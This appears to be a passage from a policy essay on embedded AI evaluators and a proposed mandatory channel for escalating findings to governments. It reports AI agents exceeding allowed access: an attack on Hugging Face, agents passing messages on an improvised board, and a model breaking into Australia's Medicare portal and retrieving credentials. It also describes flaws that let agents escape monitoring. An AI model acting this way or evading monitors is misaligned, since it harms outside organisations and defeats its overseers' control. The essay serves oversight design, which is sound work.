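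Apollo could next try the board. Infobae reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will receive full reports and can speak directly with evaluators. Direct contact would help because managers would not control everything the directors hear. Infobae does not report whether an evaluator can demand a meeting or must wait for the committee to call one. The difference would matter a lot in week five, when Apollo would have no finished report to send.

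In 2024 OpenAI's *update on safety and security practices* said that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Delaying a release would not stop the model in this case, which is already running inside the company, though the directors might have other powers to stop it. The directors are also part of the operator, so a warning to them bypasses the managers but not the company. By contrast, an American auditor must go to the SEC if a warning to the board gets no result.

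The route to the public is slower. Apollo will publish two reports and can draw its own conclusions, but OpenAI may ask for redactions, including of the evidence for those conclusions. Apollo also cannot publish what employees have told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. The engineer's hint would therefore stay out of the report unless OpenAI confirmed it or the researchers found, say, a dated log showing that managers knew.

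Apollo has a useful right to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and to explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. It can do the same for redactions. Michael Atkinson did much the same with the intelligence complaint of 2019, but Congress could then demand the complaint itself. Readers of Apollo's report couldn't demand the missing information, though a regulator or a court might be able to.

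Transluce would be less able to raise an alarm if it made the same discovery, because it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about.

OpenAI's protocols also provide for "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, the phrase usually means that someone who finds a flaw tells the company first and waits before telling the public. The wait protects people if the company uses the time to repair the flaw, but not if managers have known about it for a month and done nothing.

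The last possibility is to alert a government. Infobae and Boise State Public Radio both describe the terms, but neither mentions a right to take an urgent finding to officials. California's reporting route for the public covers only incidents, and a confidentiality clause could also be an obstacle. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause might also forbid a private call to an official, depending on its wording, so an evaluator would want a lawyer's opinion before calling.

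Governments can act without waiting for evaluators to raise an alarm. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's announcement. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. If it is roughly right, an evaluator who could report to the state would have had many occasions to do so.

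### What the evaluators asked for

Evaluators had set out their own terms two months earlier in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter is dated 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its choice of Faculty. More than 100 people signed it at first, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and more than 200 had signed by October. The table compares some of its conditions with OpenAI's terms.

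| What the signatories asked for | What OpenAI agreed in November |
|---|---|
| Prompt, unfiltered communication with boards and "other privileged oversight bodies" | The board's safety committee gets full reports and can speak directly to evaluators |
| Redaction within a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
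| Access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged staff | Access to agreed models and records |
| Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | Apollo can speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| No other significant business with AI companies, and no payment that depends on the findings | OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire, but not METR or Transluce |

Paying for an evaluation does not by itself breach the last condition, as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. An evaluator might still soften a report in the hope of another contract, so the signatories also wanted protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

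The letter comes closest to describing a bypass channel in the phrase "other privileged oversight bodies". This could cover a regulator or a government institute, but the letter doesn't define it, and a company could read it as meaning only its own committees. The signatories also asked for permission to communicate, without proposing a duty to warn anyone or a duty on the recipient to reply. Even if a company accepted every condition, its evaluators would have a channel they could choose not to use, and using it could end their relationship with the company.

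Some of those who signed have since accepted less. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed in a personal capacity, as did a member of METR's policy staff. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because six weeks of limited access can still produce useful findings, and an organisation that refuses the first pilot may not get to negotiate the second. But it shows that evaluators have little bargaining power when a company can choose among them and no law requires it to use any of them.

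### Why companies want limits

AI companies have plausible reasons to restrict people who can read their code. An evaluator might learn how to train a better model and later take that knowledge to a rival. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having their own employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A rule that made evaluators wait before joining an AI company would also make them more independent, because they would be less tempted to please a future employer.

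Observers are harder to justify. They might prevent a leak, but an employee is unlikely to speak frankly about a manager with someone from the company in the room.

Evaluators also need to hold some details back for security reasons, because a report that explained exactly how to disable a model's safeguards could help an attacker. The letter's signatories accepted this when they listed security and public safety among the grounds for redaction.

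The same document can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A description of how OpenAI rewards a model in training might help a competitor copy it, and might also explain why the model learned to hide its mistakes. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI decides what to hand over and may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports.

Trade secrecy is a good reason to redact a public report, but a much weaker one to keep an urgent finding from a board or a government. Officials can read the finding in confidence, as bank supervisors do with auditors' reports. Most of the published dispute has been about evaluators' freedom to publish, where the companies' case is strongest.

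The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that companies can influence a report without a formal veto. METR and Redwood changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that OpenAI's redactions and their own edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped some of their decisions about what to write and redact.

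To their credit, they were open about the worry, and it was reasonable. But it shows that evaluators can feel the same pressure as auditors to go easy on a client, even when they take no fee. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost".

### Three dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, according to thezvi. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators.

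Thezvi says the ostensible reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and takes no position on whether it justified them. The three people dismissed have since said that OpenAI is retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators, and that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised access like an employee's.

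These accounts do not settle whether OpenAI treated the three fairly. They mostly address a different issue from the one the company raised, and a company can have good grounds for dismissing someone who is right about its policy. Evaluators rely on people like Korbak to explain what a record means and which records are missing. Whoever is right, an engineer who has watched three such colleagues lose their jobs over sharing information will probably check with a manager before answering an evaluator's question.

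### Whether November's terms meet September's pledge

Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, made similar criticisms.

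Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive models and tools. OpenAI also points out that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and says it expects the relationships to deepen. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots, but there were also none when Altman made the promise in September.

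The critics are right about access. Evaluators who can discuss the company's affairs only with approved colleagues, on agreed questions, for six weeks, have less access than a normal employee. The four projects also don't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which a long-term observer would be well placed to do. Anthropic included this check in its description of embedded evaluation, but has yet to show that its evaluators can do it in practice.

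OpenAI has kept its word more fully on editorial independence. Apollo can reach conclusions the company dislikes, publish them and tell readers what is missing. This is considerably better than the strict control both companies reportedly sought in early October.

OpenAI has linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, and Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy than the pledge because it does not specify a level of access. Mowshowitz and Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, both think the pilots are worth having as a first step towards broader evaluations. Transluce's planned return in 2027 will be an early sign of whether OpenAI intends to go further.

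## What would a mandatory escalation channel for AI developers have to specify?

OpenAI's evaluators have no clear right to take an urgent finding to a government. A law could give evaluators that right and require them to use it, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would for a narrow class of catastrophic risks.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how evaluators could escalate serious findings in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. A developer could have no formal procedure, or it could have evaluators report to a senior employee responsible for safety, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body. For now they recommend the senior employee and the board. They would add a government body later, for particularly serious concerns that the company has failed to resolve, because they expect this step to be hard to establish while developers take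 part voluntarily. A statute would remove that difficulty by making participation mandatory, but it would have to settle the details of the procedure.

### Who has the duty

The duty has to fall on someone who sees the evidence early and can report it without too much personal risk. Company staff see it earliest. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued for an audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, but he warned that senior management can capture such a team. The team would also need a duty to tell a government, and its members would then be reporting their own employer.

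A government could post its own inspectors instead. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. As precedents, Charnock and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a federal bank regulator, which keeps staff on site at banks with assets above $500 billion. A resident inspector has no client to lose and can call a superior the same day. Officials who understand how a frontier developer works are hard to find, however. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) favours private auditors partly because high standards would then not depend entirely on governments' expertise and speed.

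In October 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee also recommended using outside experts, who would have access to AI companies' systems and be required to report to the government the risks and incidents they identify, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. This is close to a mandatory channel, but the duty to report would need a threshold for which risks to include.

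Embedded evaluators are probably the best choice for now because some are already inside the companies. The law should place the duty to report on the evaluation organisation and also let any individual evaluator report if the organisation does not. Charnock and colleagues want individuals to be protected against retaliation by their own organisation as well as by the developer, which matters when the organisation wants another contract. The law would also have to override confidentiality clauses that forbid evaluators from contacting officials. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors" that protect auditors from legal action if they act in good faith and follow established practice.

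### Which events trigger it

Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting reports to a government to cases such as potential legal violations or imminent threats to safety, and leave the exact criteria open. The word "imminent" would cause the same trouble as "flagrant" does for US inspectors general, because the overseer decides what it means. It is harder to argue about an event that two people could confirm from the same records. A law could list events like these:

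| Event | When the duty applies |
|---|---|
| A model enters another organisation's computers without permission | At once |
| A model disables or evades the company's monitoring | At once |
| Evaluators find a gap that leaves some of the AI agents' activity unmonitored | If the company has not closed the gap within 24 hours |
| A model passes a danger threshold in the company's own safety framework, and the company has not applied the safeguards it promised | At once |
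| The company destroys relevant records or refuses access that it agreed to give | At once for destruction, after 24 hours for refusal |

The 24 hours for repairs would prevent many unnecessary alerts. In March 2026 an evaluator from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. One flaw let an agent escape monitoring if someone changed a single setting that labelled its traffic. Another left subagents, the helpers an agent starts, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the second flaw less than 24 hours after METR identified it, too soon for a minister to have done anything useful.

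A repair period makes less sense once a model has entered another organisation's computers. The AI company cannot repair those computers, and that organisation needs to know what happened.

The channel would also need a rule for near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats how far a risk has materialised as one of seven design choices. If a model tries to break out and the safeguards stop it, the attempt could go into the evaluator's next regular report. Repeated attempts would justify an alert, because the safeguards may fail on a later one.

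Any list will miss some dangers, particularly in a field that changes this quickly. The law would therefore need a further clause covering anything the evaluator reasonably believes could cause serious harm before the next regular report. This would bring back discretion, but only for cases outside the list.

### Who receives the alert, and how soon

An alert should go to a minister and a technical institute at the same time, through a desk staffed day and night, because the minister has authority but may not understand the alert, and the institute that does understand it may have no power to act. If a separate regulator can give the company orders, it should receive a copy too.

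The recipient needs more detail than the public does. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving it a tailored, largely unredacted report. An earlier paper, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), similarly proposes sending commercially sensitive information only to the government. Other developers would receive information about risks and how to reduce them, provided they contributed information themselves.

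Under the FRONTIER Act, a reluctant verifier could postpone the 72-hour deadline by testing for longer. Starting the count when an evaluator first records a listed event would close that gap. Evaluators could have 24 hours to send a provisional notice and 72 hours to send a fuller one. The provisional notice could be half a page, giving the event, the model, the time, whether the danger continues and who else it may affect.

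### What the developer and the public learn

Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, without letting them influence the auditor's conclusions. In an emergency, the company should get that opportunity after the alert is sent. It could receive a copy when the government does and send its corrections directly to the government office handling the alert.

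As an exception, an evaluator who suspects that managers are hiding evidence could alert the government first. The government could then order the company to preserve its records before explaining why. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators of an AI agent would need logs of its activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days could destroy evidence unintentionally, so the duty to keep them has to begin before any alert.

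Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer would have a narrow right to redact them, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Three months is a long time to keep an emergency from the public, but an immediate report could reveal an unfixed flaw to attackers. One compromise would be to disclose within 14 days that an alert exists and publish its substance once the flaw is fixed, or after 90 days at the latest. The 90-day limit matters because the company and the government may both prefer not to publish.

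### What the addressee must do, and who checks

The recipient should have to reply in writing, perhaps within seven days, saying what it will do or why it will do nothing. The first response should require little effort, such as a call to the company, a request for logs or a warning to likely victims. Restricting a model should require a separate decision, based on stronger evidence, in which the developer has a right to be heard.

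A company that expects an alert to end in a fine has more reason to hide things from evaluators. The Australian committee's final report recommended a partial solution for companies' own reports, according to a law firm's summary, Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could not impose penalties using information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently. Extending this protection to evaluators' alerts would be reasonable if the company had cooperated, but hard to defend if it had concealed the event.

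Embedded evaluators are well placed to check the repair because they can repeat the test that exposed the flaw, but they may have become friendly with the engineers who fixed it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' peers from outside the developer periodically review the embedded team's findings. Brundage and colleagues would go further and create an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The same body could publish a list of alerts that the government had left unanswered.

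### A log of decisions not to escalate

An evaluator who considers raising an alert but decides against it should have to record the decision. The entry would give the date, the event, the evidence, the reason for not reporting it and the name of anyone who disagreed. The auditor of auditors could read the entries each quarter and publish how many there were, which would help outsiders interpret a lack of alerts.

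OpenAI's account of events before the attack on Hugging Face shows how such a record could help. In late May 2026 an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. Security staff made repairs, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. The leaders who dealt with the incident in July did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the messages between agents. A log entry would have given a second reader a chance to ask why the agents were writing to one another, and given the leaders in July a record to search, though it would not have helped the team in May understand what it was seeing.

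Logs also carry a legal risk. Charnock and colleagues note that courts may compel the disclosure of incident reports and board minutes once a company has shared them. An evaluator who expects a hostile lawyer to read an entry will write as little as possible. The law could reduce this problem by letting only the reviewing body see the log, except in proceedings against the evaluator.

### How many alarms would be false

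Serious emergencies are presumably rare, so even careful evaluators would send more false alarms than real ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose evaluators complete 200 reviews a year and 1% involve a true emergency. The evaluators recognise 90% of the emergencies and raise a false alarm in 5% of the other reviews.

- True alerts: 200 × 1% × 90% = 1.8 a year
- False alerts: 198 × 5% = 9.9 a year
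- Share of alerts that are real: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 9.9) = 15%

The recipient would get about one alert a month, and roughly five out of six would be wrong. A minister who had interrupted a week's work for each of five false alarms might well ignore the next alert.

Now suppose a second team reviews each alert within 48 hours. It confirms 90% of the real emergencies that reach it and 10% of the false alarms.

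| Each year | First review only | After a second review |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies reported | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| False alarms | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 15% | 62% |
| Emergencies missed | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Added delay | None | 48 hours |

The second review removes nine out of ten false alarms, but it delays every real warning by two days and increases missed emergencies from one every five years to about one every two and a half. Two days could be too long if an AI agent is still inside somebody else's network.

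The provisional notice could avoid this problem. Every first alert could go to the technical desk immediately, and the second review would decide only whether it also goes to the minister. The desk would then read about 12 notices a year and the minister between two and three. The desk could warn a likely victim during those two days, and it would still have the notices the second team wrongly rejected. For the most urgent events on the list, the minister could receive the first notice too.

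The result depends heavily on how common emergencies are, which nobody knows. If one review in 1,000 involved an emergency, just 2% of the first alerts would be real, compared with about half if one in 20 did. The table's figures also hold only if the second team's mistakes are independent of the first team's. If the second team reads the same summary and trusts the same faulty test, it will confirm more of the false alarms.

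### The Medicare portal

A recent case shows which delays a channel could shorten. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation. The model was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It had trouble finding the figures, then found a way into the non-public part of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands and opened internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

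Emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament show what happened next. The table uses the Australian dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Delay | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Better detection |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Australian government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | A duty to report within hours |
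| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days | A staffed desk with instructions on whom to tell |

OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and may have known slightly earlier, so the split between the first two stages is approximate.

No reporting duty could have removed the first 54 days, because nobody knew there was anything to report. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. An embedded evaluator would probably also have missed it in June. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff to review it urgently. An evaluator could test that claim by trying to get similar activity past the monitors, as METR did at Anthropic.

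The 29 days from 12 August are different because OpenAI already knew. A 72-hour deadline starting then would have brought the warning to Australia by 15 August, 26 days sooner. An ordinary duty on OpenAI to file an incident report would have saved the same time if OpenAI had complied. A duty on the evaluator would have helped only if OpenAI had failed to report and the evaluator could see the security team's records.

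The channel's trigger would also have had to cover the event. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". A channel reserved for catastrophic risks, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would almost certainly have saved no time, while a rule about unauthorised access to other organisations' computers would have applied on the first day anyone knew about it.

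The last nine days were partly the government's responsibility. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, after a minister's representative suggested telling it because "we will get asked when they were advised". Some of this time went on necessary checks, but staff would have started them sooner if OpenAI had called a staffed desk and sent the evidence at the same time.

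Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had fallen short. *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language article in The Insider, reports his remarks and government sources' preliminary view that OpenAI was unlikely to have broken Australian law.

The email was inaccurate as well as late. It told Services Australia that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials (passwords or keys), but the company's statement at the end of September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Early notices will often contain such mistakes, so a channel needs to require developers to correct them. Requiring developers to be certain of every fact before giving notice would bring back the delay.

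The documents also show why the law should set a date for publication. On 18 September a security official at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. He may have had good security reasons, but the portal had already been offline for three days.

The delays seem to have done little damage, but anyone else could have found the flaw during the 88 days it stayed open on a public website after OpenAI's model found it. For at least 34 of those days, OpenAI had already recorded the flaw.

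### Objections to a mandatory channel

An alert need not contain much of the valuable information that companies worry a channel would leak. An official who learns that a model has entered a hospital's computers can act without knowing how the company trained the model. Fuller reports could leak from the government office that receives them, so the office would have to handle them as carefully as other confidential files.

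The risk of losing access is more serious. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may be less willing to volunteer if evaluators can report them to a government. A law that created a duty to report but no right of access would probably make oversight worse. The law has to create both and cover every frontier developer, so that no company suffers for being more open than its rivals. Even then, employees may censor themselves or move awkward discussions where evaluators cannot see them. Some loss of candour is likely, and the channel has to be valuable enough to justify it.

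If the law punishes silence but never false alarms, evaluators might also protect themselves by reporting every doubt, and the addressee would face far more than 12 notices a year. A second review helps, as does publishing each evaluator's record of confirmed and unconfirmed alerts. Fining honest mistakes would be unwise, because many evaluators already have financial reasons to stay quiet.

A minister may be too friendly or too hostile to the company, or may lack the expertise to judge the alert. Sending the alert to a technical institute at the same time supplies the expertise and makes bias easier to spot, since the institute's staff will know if the minister has ignored their advice. A duty to publish reasons adds some pressure, but no bypass channel can make a minister act if they are determined not to.

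No minister runs an AI company the way the Justice Secretary runs prisons, so a strong channel requires a regulator with the legal power to restrict a model. A government can still act usefully without that power. Services Australia, for example, had no authority over OpenAI but closed the hole by taking its own portal offline.

National borders complicate the channel. OpenAI's security team was in San Francisco and the damaged website was in Australia, so a report to the American government alone might not have reached the people who could fix it. According to Piper Alderman, the Australian committee suggested that companies training models abroad could meet its requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. An evaluator could then alert one institute, which would have to pass the warning to any affected country within a few hours. However, a government might hold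 back a warning that embarrassed one of its leading companies. Letting evaluators also write directly to the affected country would fix this, though the company's home government might object on security grounds.

### The case for staying voluntary

Supporters of a voluntary approach think AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed new duties, and that governments should first find out what existing law doesn't cover. Australia took this view in its National AI Plan of December 2025, which relied on general laws and set up an AI Safety Institute without statutory powers. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed this "nuanced approach, premised on a regulatory gap-analysis", because AI's uses are complex and diverse. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons noted that the plan reduced the compliance burden on companies.

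Charnock and colleagues observe that one-off voluntary projects in embedded evaluation are easy to set up and let both sides try new methods and build trust before committing for longer. Without a formal escalation procedure, a company can also use the emergency processes it already has. METR's work at Anthropic supports this, since METR's public report describes no such procedure but Anthropic still repaired a serious flaw within a day. A statute written before the pilots finish could lock in the wrong escalation triggers for years.

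This is a good argument for keeping the list of events in regulations, which a government can amend quickly, but a weaker one against having any duty at all. Anthropic had invited METR in and wanted to know about the flaw. A duty is for companies that would rather wait, or that mean to report but do it badly. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

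The same gap had appeared in July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out this delay and argues for stronger requirements to share information.

Australia abandoned its voluntary approach within a year. On 10 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate to require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation and to notify it rapidly of incidents, with a new regulator and significant penalties. A review of the Medicare breach, published the same day, recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement came without draft legislation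 and left the thresholds open. The announced duty to notify falls on the companies, and the government has not yet said whether their evaluators will have one too.
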